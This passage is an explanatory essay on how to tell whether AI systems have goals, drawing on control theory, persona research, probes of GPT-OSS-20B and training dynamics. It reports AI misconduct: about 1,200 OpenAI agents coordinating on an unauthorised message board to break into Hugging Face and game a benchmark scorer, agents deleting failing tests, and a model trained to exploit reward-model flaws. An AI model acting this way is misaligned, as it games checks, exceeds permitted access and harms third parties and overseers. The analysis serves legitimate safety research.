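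The argument about boundaries is also weaker than the other three. An observer who moves the boundary is asking about a different system, and two systems can have different goals without contradiction. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries may be a special case, so they do not rest their argument on boundaries alone. In practice, though, someone who is free to redraw the boundary after every failed prediction can defend any claim about a goal. Fixing the boundary before looking at the results prevents this.

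### Characters and the network that produces them

It is harder to draw a boundary around a character than around a machine, because a character is not a removable part. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) call a model that has only been pre-trained a *simulator* and the characters it portrays *simulacra*. If the text begins as a dialogue with a friendly assistant, the most plausible continuation is what a friendly assistant would say. The more convincing the portrayal, the more the character can appear to have goals. On their view, the simulator itself has no goals. When a user coaxes threats out of a chatbot, the threats come from another character and do not reveal a hidden agenda of the network.

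"Role play with large language models" adds that the simulator never settles on one character, and uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and a human tries to guess it. When the human gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the human regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. So the chatbot had not chosen an object at the start and was only keeping each answer consistent with the earlier ones.

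If goals work the same way, a model may have no stored target to compare anything with. Shanahan and colleagues point out that this is easy to fix in the game by letting the chatbot write the object down in a hidden note. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they have somewhere to record a goal too.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, apply a similar idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They suggest that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the main way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what this character would do.

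In one example from Marks and colleagues, someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a misguided goal in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that any part of training had encouraged this goal. The network seems to have filled in the kind of secret an AI character would have. A model's statement about its goals may therefore describe the character it has been led to play.

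Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything the model does. On what they call the operating system view, the network runs the character much as the laws of physics govern people, and any goals belong to the character. On the opposite view, the network is an alien creature that uses the Assistant as a mask and could drop it to pursue its own goals.

They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism chooses which character to play. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the user still gets a false impression. Similarly, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch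 between characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

A coin-flip experiment gives some evidence that a network can show preferences in text that isn't the Assistant's. In the prompt, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it a dice problem if a coin lands heads, or ask it to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the network has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference for the more agreeable task held across many variants. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each side about 50%.

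The network may have acquired the preference itself. But Marks and colleagues also suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other writing, or that the network may have learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Other observations count against the idea that the network pursues its own goals everywhere. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file.

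One can attribute goals to the character, because doing so yields good predictions while the character lasts, or to the network, because it remains when the character changes and the choice of character may itself serve some end. One can also attribute goals to neither, because playing someone with a goal is different from having one. Shanahan and colleagues concede that this distinction starts to look "a little moot" when the role play has real effects, for example through email. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive, and suspect that such questions may have no determinate answer for current models.

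Changing the character while keeping the weights fixed can at least help narrow down which system has the goal. If the coding agent deletes failing tests only when it plays an eager assistant, the goal is best attributed to that character. If it also deletes them when it plays both a cautious reviewer and a bored student, the network is the better candidate. The coin-flip results show that even this evidence can have several explanations.

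### Many agents acting together

A system can also have a goal that none of its parts has. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a *critic* predicts the reward for each possible action and an *actor* uses those predictions to choose an action. In one graph of this system, their algorithm identifies the actor and the critic as separate agents. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is to rate accurately. High reward is a goal of the two together but not of either alone. A graph with fewer variables shows a single agent that tries to influence the reward, and they consider both graphs accurate.

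Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can also undercount agents. When a person and a robot work towards exactly the same utility, it merges them into one agent, which the researchers count as an error. This makes it hard to tell whether a large group is a single system or several agents that share a goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each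 in its own isolated environment. The agents found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats. About 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, as The Decoder recounts. But METR's reconstruction, in noze's summary, was that they wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The break-in fits either aim, and experiments like those with the mouse could help to separate them. If agents in a simulated rerun already had the solutions and still went after the scorer, stealing solutions was not the aim. If they stopped going after the scorer once knowing about it no longer helped them pass, understanding it was only a means, like the mouse's position.

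It is also unclear whose aim it was. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that the hacking had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most of those continued anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it", so it might never have attacked anything alone. Another kept using its illicit access but would not delete or reboot anything because of the "huge ethical risks". Some agents came under pressure to sacrifice themselves for the others. If any agreed, passing its own task cannot have been its only goal.

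These differences make it hard to attribute the attack to the weights. About 500 agents did not take part. To the extent that the agents ran on the same weights, the participants acted differently because of what they had read, what they had been asked to do, or chance.

The group is a better candidate. Its output was the joint attack, and the message board let agents see and act on the results of each other's attempts. That resembles a feedback loop, and the effort went on for days. But hundreds of agents each copying their neighbours might have looked much the same, even if nothing corrected the group when it strayed from a goal. To tell the difference, an experimenter could rerun the situation in a simulation, remove the most active agents or block a promising route, and see whether the group reorganised around the same goal. Measuring a goal shared by several agents would still present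 other problems.

The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment conditions produced them. Those conditions may explain the attack even though OpenAI did not intend it, because one system can cause another to have a goal without having that goal itself.

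From this evidence, it is reasonable to say that the agents who worked together through the message board were, as a group, trying to get past the scorer during those days. "OpenAI's model wants to hack companies" is a claim about the weights, and supporting it would require similar behaviour from single agents, under other prompts and with no board to read.

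## What the system measures and compares with a target

The designer of a thermostat knows what it measures because they chose the sensor and wired it to the furnace. Nobody chose an animal's sensors or a trained model's weights this way, so an observer has to experiment on the system from outside or look inside it to find out what it measures and what target it compares the measurement with.

William Powers, who applied control theory to human and animal behaviour from the 1950s onwards, devised an experiment for this purpose, the *test for the controlled variable*.

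### Pushing a statue

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, introduces the test with a life-size statue. An experimenter calculates how far a push should tilt the statue, then pushes it and finds that it tilts much less. An iron rod, for example, may be propping it up from behind. In that case the prediction was wrong because it left out the rod, and nothing is controlling the statue. But if the base tilts west whenever the experimenter pushes east, always by just enough to cancel the push, there may well be a control system.

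The experimenter follows the wires from the motors under the base to a black box, then looks for whatever informs the box about the statue. There is a photocell on a stand nearby. Covering it turns on the floodlights, but the statue resists pushes as before, so the photocell has another job. The experimenter then finds four strain gauges in the base and disconnects them, and the next push tilts the statue. (At this point an angry groundskeeper arrests the experimenter, who may have discovered a second control system.)

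The gauges measure where the statue's weight rests on the base, so the system was controlling that position. The tilt that the experimenter had in mind only varied with it. If someone hung a heavy bag on the statue's left arm, the system would presumably lean the statue to the right to bring the weight back to the centre.

In outline, the test has these steps:

1. Choose a variable that might be under control.
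2. Disturb it by different amounts and in different directions.
3. Work out how far it would move if nothing controlled it, and measure how far it does move. If the two agree, stop, because there is no sign of control.
4. If it moves much less than expected, find what opposes the disturbance.
5. Find the sensor and block it. If the system still resists, that was the wrong sensor.

The test also handles the marble in the bowl, a problem case for behavioural definitions of goals. A prediction that accounts for the bowl's slope matches what the marble does, just as one that accounts for the iron rod matches the propped-up statue. A thermostat is ordinary physics too, so a complete prediction would also match its behaviour. The last step distinguishes the thermostat from the marble, because wrapping the thermostat's sensor in insulation stops the regulation but leaves the furnace and the house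 intact, whereas the bowl has no sensor to cover.

### How much of the disturbance remains

The size of the remaining error depends on the loop gain. Let *d* be the error that a steady disturbance would cause if nothing opposed it, *e* the error that remains once the system has settled, and *G* the loop gain. The system's response removes *G* times the remaining error, so

e = d − Ge, which gives e = d / (1 + G).

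Suppose a push would tilt an uncontrolled statue by 10 degrees. With a loop gain of 9, the controlled statue tilts by 10 / (1 + 9) = 1 degree, and the motors cancel the other 9. The same formula gives the small loss of speed in the cruise control, where the gain was 100.

An experimenter can also calculate the gain from the remaining tilt. If the 10-degree push leaves a tilt of 4 degrees, the gain is 10 / 4 − 1 = 1.5, which is weak control. A gain of zero leaves the whole 10 degrees. Control therefore varies in strength, and someone has to decide how much of it a claim about a goal requires. The formula assumes that the response is proportional to the error. A system that instead keeps adding to its correction while any error remains can reduce a steady error to zero.

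### Why controlled variables are easy to miss

In the main experiment of *The Nature of Robots*, a person watches three cursors, one above another, drift slowly left and right across a screen. A single handle moves all of them. Each cursor's position combines its own disturbance, D, with the position of the handle, H, and the program reverses the handle's effect on the middle cursor:

C1 = D1 + H

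C2 = D2 − H

C3 = D3 + H

The person picks a cursor and holds it still for about a minute. To keep the middle cursor at zero, the person must keep the handle position H equal to the disturbance D2 the whole time, although D2 never appears on the screen. People manage this after a little practice. Powers gives a typical correlation of 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance, but only about 0.1 between the handle and the cursor being controlled.

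An observer who searched these data for the cause of the hand's movements would pick the disturbance and dismiss the cursor, although the person can see only the cursor. A well-controlled variable hardly changes, so it correlates with almost nothing. An observer could make the same mistake with an AI agent's logs. If a coding agent always repairs the build before doing anything else, the state of the build will look unimportant in its logs.

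The differences between the cursors' positions are also variables. The difference C1 − C2 equals D1 − D2 + 2H, so a person can keep the top two cursors level with each other while both move around the screen. The difference C1 − C3 equals D1 − D3 whatever the person does, so nobody can control it with this handle.

The experiment shows that when somebody is controlling a variable, the usual search for stimulus and response can overlook it. Powers thought the experiment could also prove that all the life sciences had been using the wrong model of behaviour, but that goes too far, because he had asked people to hold something steady.

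People watching a system tend to overlook what it is keeping at a target. In *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017), 102 visitors to a university open day watched a video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one loop of a knotted rubber band. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot while the person on the right moved about freely. None of the visitors correctly guessed the left-hand person's instructions, and many thought that person was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online version, 26 of 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before guessed correctly. Telling people to watch the knot made no real difference: 5 of 40 were right, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen.

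The kangaroos in the left pen's trail came from the movements of the person holding the right pen. To keep the knot still, the person holding the left pen had to roughly mirror those movements, so the left pen's trail recorded the disturbances. Likewise, a long and odd series of commands from an AI agent may reflect the obstacles it met more than anything it was trying to produce.

### What a passed test leaves open

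Some viewers of the rubber band video answered that the person on the left had to do the opposite of the person on the right. With two equal loops, this predicts almost the same movements as keeping the knot over the dot, so disturbing the knot by moving the right pen cannot distinguish the two explanations. Making one loop stiffer could, because the left hand could then no longer keep the knot in place by mirroring the right.

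When two variables vary together, an experimenter has to find a disturbance that affects only one of them. This rules out particular alternatives, but there are always more that nobody has thought of, so the result is best stated with the alternatives the experimenter excluded.

Passing the test also doesn't establish whose goal it is. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on the behaviour of honeybees, treats the knee jerk as a case of control. A doctor's tap on the tendon below the knee stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh. The muscle contracts against the stretch, and the leg kicks. A small loop within the patient is holding the muscle's length near a target, but it would be odd to say that the patient was trying to do so.

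A system can also fail the test and still have the goal. The push may be stronger than it can resist, or the system may be unable to sense that something has changed.

The test is easiest to apply to trained models that work as agents, because they receive the results of their actions. Suppose a coding agent has made all of a project's tests pass and has moved on to writing documentation. An experimenter then breaks a function without telling the agent, and the next test report shows a failure. If the agent goes back and repairs the function, and does the same for several different breakages, it is controlling the test results or something that goes along with them. The experimenter can block the sensor by sending the agent an old report in which every test passes, and the repairs should then stop.

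One rival explanation is that the agent is controlling whether the program works. The experimenter can check this by adding a bug that obviously garbles the program's printed output but that no test covers. If the agent makes every failing test pass but leaves the garbled output alone, even though it has read that output and has fixed similar bugs before, it is controlling the test results.

Reaching a place is a slightly different kind of goal, because the agent does not have to hold anything steady until it arrives. An experimenter can disturb the route instead, for example by moving an agent two squares to the left as it crosses a grid. If the agent was following a fixed list of moves, it will finish two squares to the left of its destination. If it still reaches the destination, it has corrected for the push. But an agent with a stored table that gives the right move for every square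 would also correct for the push, without comparing its position with anything. An experimenter could detect the table by moving the destination, like the water in the rat's maze, because the agent would still go to the old location.

### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal's team examined GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download, in a setting of this kind. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time and saw the updated grid after each.

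The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes without loops. The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. The model made no mistakes on open floors but was right only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues had also tried grids partly hidden by fog, but dropped them because even a much stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, kept heading into dead ends it had already seen, and such failures reveal little about what a model is trying to do.

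They then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring each grid, turning it by 90 degrees, flipping it across its diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. Over 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, as one would expect if the model were heading for the goal wherever it was. However, if the original grids already had goals in all directions from the start, a habit such as preferring moves to the right would hurt performance on the original grids as often as on the mirrored ones, and the comparison could miss it.

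In other grids, a locked door stood between the model and the goal, and the model fetched a key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

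Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt's lengthy explanation of how keys and doors work may also have contributed. Either way, "it takes the shortest route to the goal" does not fully describe the model's behaviour. The detours are also evidence that the model corrects for errors, since it reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with a useless key and so nearly always got back on course after going for one.

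### Reading a map from the activations

*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes on the way from its input to its output. The researchers trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations from just before it began to reason about a move. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The predictions for all the squares together formed a map.

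A non-linear probe, which has a hidden layer, got about 70% of squares right overall and 75.7% on the 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activations, got 39.1% right on the same grids. The non-linear probe may do some computation that the model itself never does, but the activations were its only source of information about each grid, so they must contain information about the map.

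The probe's map is blurred. The probe tends to mark several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, and it identifies walls poorly. But its top prediction for the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the correct square, even on the largest grids.

Such a map does not by itself amount to a represented goal. The prompt had shown the model where everything was, and the map includes walls, which the model was not trying to reach. To treat a square as a target, the model would have to compare that square with its current position and choose moves that reduce the distance between them.

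Probes could also estimate how many steps remained to the goal, usually to within about three. This comes closer to showing a comparison with a target, because in control theory the remaining distance is the error, which each move should reduce. But the estimates accounted for less than half of the variation in the distance, and the model could be computing a distance without using it.

To test whether the model acts on its map, Arghal and colleagues checked whether the moves it got wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% were, with the share ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few inner walls. They conclude that many of the mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

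The reverse comparison weakens this conclusion. Of the moves that were wrong according to the map, 86.6% were right on the real 7 × 7 grids and 61.1% on the real 15 × 15 grids. Of all moves, 82.5% were right according to the map and about 87% were right on the real grid. So whatever the model is acting on must be more accurate than what the probe recovers.

The researchers attribute this partly to forcing a blurred map to give a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. But extra candidates leave fewer moves that could count as wrong, which makes the better fit less impressive. Because there are only four possible moves, a mistaken move will also sometimes agree with an inaccurate map by chance. The 57.9% would therefore be more informative if compared with the figure for maps with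 random errors of the same size.

The activations also contained information about future moves. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to represent part of its route before it writes anything. The improvement after reasoning is easier to explain, because the model has usually settled on a move by then.

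### Changing what is inside

All this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Researchers usually test this with *activation patching*, in which they copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes.

Arghal and colleagues prepared pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was best in both. If one layer held the information that decides the move, copying that layer's activations from one grid's run to the other's should have switched the move. They tried three layers and several places in the text, and the move never changed in 456 runs, but it did change when they copied the activations of all the layers at once. In a control where both grids had the same best move, copying activations did not change the move in any of 144 runs, so the procedure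 was not simply breaking the model.

The successful patches provide limited evidence, because replacing the activations at every layer for the text of the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer is close to giving it the other answer. The researchers infer that the relevant information is spread over many layers, which is plausible, but they have not found an internal goal that can be changed without changing anything else.

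In earlier work from 2023, Turner, Mini and colleagues studied a much smaller network that had learned by reinforcement learning to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They identified eleven channels, sets of activations laid out like a map of the maze, that tracked the cheese's location. They could partly redirect the mouse to places without cheese by editing these channels. This partial control is much stronger evidence of an internal target than a probe can give, although the network also had other goals that depended on the situation.

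Researchers have done comparable studies of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Bush and colleagues (2025) decoded a network's plans from its activations and showed that editing a plan changed what the network did. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) also found planning in a Sokoban network.

A plan is different from a goal, because a network could follow a stored plan without keeping track of what the plan is for. If something blocks the network's first route to the new destination after an edit, the network should find another route there if the edit changed its goal, but return to the old destination or get stuck if the edit changed only its plan.

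It is hard to tell whether a method has found a large language model's goal, because nobody knows the goal beforehand. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving a model a known goal. The researchers taught the model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams who did not know this aim then investigated the model, and three discovered it using the model's internal features, behaviour and training data.

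This suggests that such an audit can find a goal when a model has one, but it doesn't show how often the audit would report a goal in a model that had none. A team that works out the goal from the training data learns how the model came to have it, but hasn't located the state that steers the model.

### Can internal evidence settle the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard think the search for internal goals rests on a mistake. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they give two philosophical objections and an experiment. They also criticise behavioural measures.

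One objection is that systems can realise the same goal in many ways. Two networks that head for cheese may have nothing in common inside, and a single network may have several mechanisms for reaching it. A probe that detects the goal in one system may therefore miss it in another, which makes it hard to build a general goal detector. The objection is less serious for an experiment that finds and changes a state inside one model and observes the effect, because it doesn't assume that other models work the same way. Several mechanisms within one model would still be a problem, since editing one could leave the others working. The patching results for GPT-OSS-20B may be an example of this.

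The other objection concerns a mouse whose goal lies partly outside its head. Rajcic and Søgaard suppose that the mouse searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also mention an astronaut who believes she is flying to the Evening Star and is in fact flying to Venus.

The mouse fits Powers's view that a system controls what it senses. It controls its closeness to yellow things, and cheese is a correlated variable that matters to the people watching. If the mouse runs to a block of yellow plastic as eagerly as to cheese, "it wants something yellow" is the better description, and one that an internal state could match. The astronaut is different because the Evening Star *is* Venus, so no disturbance could move one without the other, and the name we use for her destination makes no difference to where she will steer.

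The same paper also cites a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and infers that the mice need not represent the goal itself to reach it. If that is right, researchers who look only for a stored representation of the goal may be looking for the wrong thing. A control system acts on the error, and an animal or a model could track how far it still has to go without separately representing the goal.

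Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups lay in different places. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used might be responsible, but they favour the explanation that networks do not directly encode goals.

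A toy network suggests why the classifier might fail even when the weights contain the information it needs. The network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, so only the product *ab* matters. Suppose one task requires a product of 6 and the other a product of −6. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both solve the first task, and (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both solve the second. No straight line through the plane of possible weights separates the first two pairs from the other two, so a linear classifier cannot learn the difference, even though multiplying the two weights reveals it. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply, but for a network with many weights it would have to learn a far more complicated rule from at most 1,000 examples.

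The classifier's failure doesn't show that the weights lack the information, because a network's weights determine everything it does with a given input. If networks trained on the two tasks sort some points differently, running them on those points will always distinguish them. If there are no such points, the networks have learned the same rule, and no method could find a difference.

The experiment also differs greatly from the studies of agents. Sorting points into groups involves no feedback and no target to approach, so it is doubtful whether these networks have goals in the relevant sense. The experiment used only the networks' weights as evidence, whereas the probes of GPT-OSS-20B used activations, which show what a model is computing about its current situation. The classifier had to find a pattern common to hundreds of separately trained networks, while a researcher with one large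 model can change its goal in the prompt and compare its activations before and after.

The result is a reason not to train a detector on the weights of some models and trust it on others, but it gives little reason to expect experiments within a single large model to fail.

### What the condition requires

To claim that a model's behaviour meets the second condition, an observer should name a variable and a target beforehand, and show that the model cancels much more of a disturbance than it would without feedback. The correction should stop when the model can no longer sense the variable. The observer should also state which correlated variables the experiment has ruled out.

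Saying that the model *represents* the target requires stronger evidence. Changing some internal state must change what the model pursues while leaving its abilities otherwise intact. A different next move is not enough, since almost any interference might cause that. In a grid, if the edit changes the target to a new square, the model should head for that square from several starting points, go around walls to reach it, and return to its course after being pushed off it.

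By this standard, there is fairly good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B corrects its course towards the goal square, although nobody has yet deliberately pushed it off its route. It is still unclear whether the model has an internal target. The evidence for one is stronger in the maze network, because researchers could change where the mouse went by editing the channels that tracked the cheese.

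## The sign of the feedback and whether the error shrinks

A system can measure a variable, compare it with a target and still push the variable further from it, as the thermostat with swapped wires does. The third condition excludes such systems by requiring the error to shrink. The direction and strength of the system's response to an error determine whether it shrinks.

### What the sign is relative to

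A minus sign in a controller's design does not by itself make the feedback negative. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give the standard definition for a simple system,

dx/dt = cx + bu

where *x* is the error, *u* is the controller's output, *c* gives how the error changes if nothing acts on it, and *b* gives the effect of the output. If the controller sets *u = gx*, the feedback is negative when *g* and *b* have opposite signs and positive when they have the same sign. The number *g* belongs to the controller and *b* to whatever the controller acts on, so nobody can tell the sign from the controller alone.

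In Powers's example with three cursors, suppose a person always moves the handle left when a cursor drifts right. That rule steadies the top cursor but drives the middle one off the screen, because the program reverses the handle's effect on it.

The sign also depends on the variable. A coding agent that deletes a failing test brings the number of failures closer to zero but takes the project further from being fully tested. The sign depends on the target too. Letting a room cool from 68°F reduces the error if the target is 65°F and increases it if the target is 72°F. The claim that "the feedback is negative" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies the variable, the target, and which way the output moves the variable.

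### One equation for two kinds of loop

Consider a regulator that acts in steps. At each step it measures the error *e* and makes a correction of *k* times that error, so that

next e = e − ke = (1 − k)e

Gradient descent follows the same equation when the loss is a simple bowl. Let the loss be ½a(w − w\*)², where *w* is a weight, *w\** is its best value and *a* is the *curvature*, which is large when the bowl is steep and narrow. The gradient is a(w − w\*). With a learning rate of *h*, the update gives

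next w − w\* = (1 − ha)(w − w\*)

The error is now the distance from the best weight, and *k* is *ha*, the learning rate times the curvature. Starting from an error of 8, three values of *k* give:

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | −12 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | −27 |

With *k* = 0.5, the error halves at each step. With *k* = −0.5, the sign is wrong, so the error grows by half at each step. With *k* = 2.5, the system pushes in the right direction but overshoots so much that it ends up further from the target, on the other side.

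The error shrinks only if 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, so *k* must be between 0 and 2. If *k* is exactly 1, the error disappears in one step. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the system overshoots every time but still settles, and if *k* is exactly 2, it swings back and forth forever.

The one-weight network that learned to output 3 has a curvature of 1, so its learning rate of 0.1 gave a *k* of 0.1. With a learning rate of 2.5, the weight would have gone from 1 to 6 and then to −1.5, moving further from 3 each time. The cruise control could have a loop gain of 100 without its error growing only because the calculation assumed that the car responded instantly.

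In the last two columns of the table, the errors have the same sizes (8, 12, 18 and 27). Someone who records only the size of the error, like the loss in a training log, cannot tell a wrong sign from too much gain. The two problems need different remedies, because reducing the gain enough will make the loop with *k* = 2.5 converge but will only slow the divergence of the loop with the wrong sign.

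### Networks trained at the limit

A real network has many weights, and its loss is more sharply curved in some directions than in others. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. A learning rate of 0.09 gives *k* = 1.8 and *k* = 0.09, and both errors shrink. With a learning rate of 0.11, the steep direction has *k* = 2.2 and its error grows, while the error in the shallow direction still shrinks slowly. For both errors to shrink at a learning rate *h*, the largest curvature, which the paper calls the *sharpness*, must therefore stay below 2/*h*.

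They then measured the sharpness of real networks during training. One small network learned to classify 5,000 photographs with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. Its sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped.

The equation predicts this much, but the network did not diverge. The loss started falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in a range of networks and tasks. When they raised the limit from 200 to 300 by lowering the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness immediately climbed again and stopped at the new limit.

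The equation fails here because a network's loss is not exactly quadratic. A loop can therefore be unstable near its target without its error growing forever. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 within a distance of 1 from its minimum, and beyond that rises in a straight line with a slope of 1. With a learning rate of 2.5, an error of 0.4 becomes −0.6, then 0.9, then −1.35. The weight is now on the straight part, where every step has the same length, so the error alternates between 1.15 and −1.35.

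This explains how the swings can stop growing, but not why a real network goes on improving. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which the swings stop growing and training goes on improving, and proves for a large region of starting points why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/h. Researchers are still working on the theory, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

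The experiments used the whole training set for every step, which developers almost never do. When each step uses a small random sample, the learning rate and the sample size still affect the sharpness, but it does not settle at a single value. These results are therefore not a reliable guide to how close a large language model comes to the limit.

These runs do show that a claim that "the error shrinks" needs to specify a timescale, since the loss often rose from one step to the next but fell over hundreds of steps. The sharpness also returns to 2/h, much as a room returns to 65°F, but it isn't regulated. No part of the training program measures the sharpness or compares it with anything, so in that respect it is like the marble in the bowl.

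### A reward with the wrong sign

Researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model with its reward reversed (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). They were teaching versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. People read four continuations of a passage and chose the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model that gave each continuation a score, *r*, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to get high scores.

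High scores alone would have ruined the text. A model that the team trained on an automatic cheerfulness score, without any restraint, wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" The team therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from what the original model would have written. If *D* measures the departure and β sets the strength of the penalty, the full reward is

R = r − βD

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. They report that training still held the model to natural language. If each term had simply changed sign once, the model would have earned −r + βD, so it would have gained by departing from natural language and should have produced gibberish.

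They do not write out the arithmetic, but their account makes sense if the penalty changed sign twice. Reversing the whole reward *R* gives −r + βD. Reversing the penalty within it once more gives

−r − βD

The penalty has its normal sign again, and only the score is still reversed. This also fits the paper's remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text.

Training then pushed the model toward fluent text with the lowest possible score. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like the cord Toyota's workers can pull to stop a production line would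 have let any rater halt the training.

This model wrote fluently and steered every passage to the same kind of ending, as if it had been designed to, whereas gibberish would have looked like a fault. An observer could have found out which way training was moving the score, but would have needed to know what the developers intended to tell that the direction was wrong. A loop built to lower the score behaves exactly like one that was meant to raise it but had its sign reversed.

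That knowledge matters for a claim about the training loop, which was enlarging the error its developers cared about, but much less for a claim about the trained model. If the model pursued anything, the best candidate is the explicit text it reliably produced.

### Does anyone have to know the sign in advance?

A person who turns an unfamiliar tap to get warmer water, and gets colder water, turns it the other way. For a long time engineers did not know whether an automatic controller could do the same smoothly and reliably. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), the control theorist Morse conjectured that no smooth controller that adapts its own gain could stabilise every system in a standard linear class without knowing the control direction, which is the sign of *b* in the equation above. Roger Nussbaum refuted the conjecture in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter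 adaptive control* (1983).

Berger and colleagues describe his idea in its simplest form. The system is again dx/dt = cx + bu, and the controller knows neither *c* nor *b*, only that *b* is not zero. It keeps a running total, *m*, of the squared error, and uses that total to set its gain:

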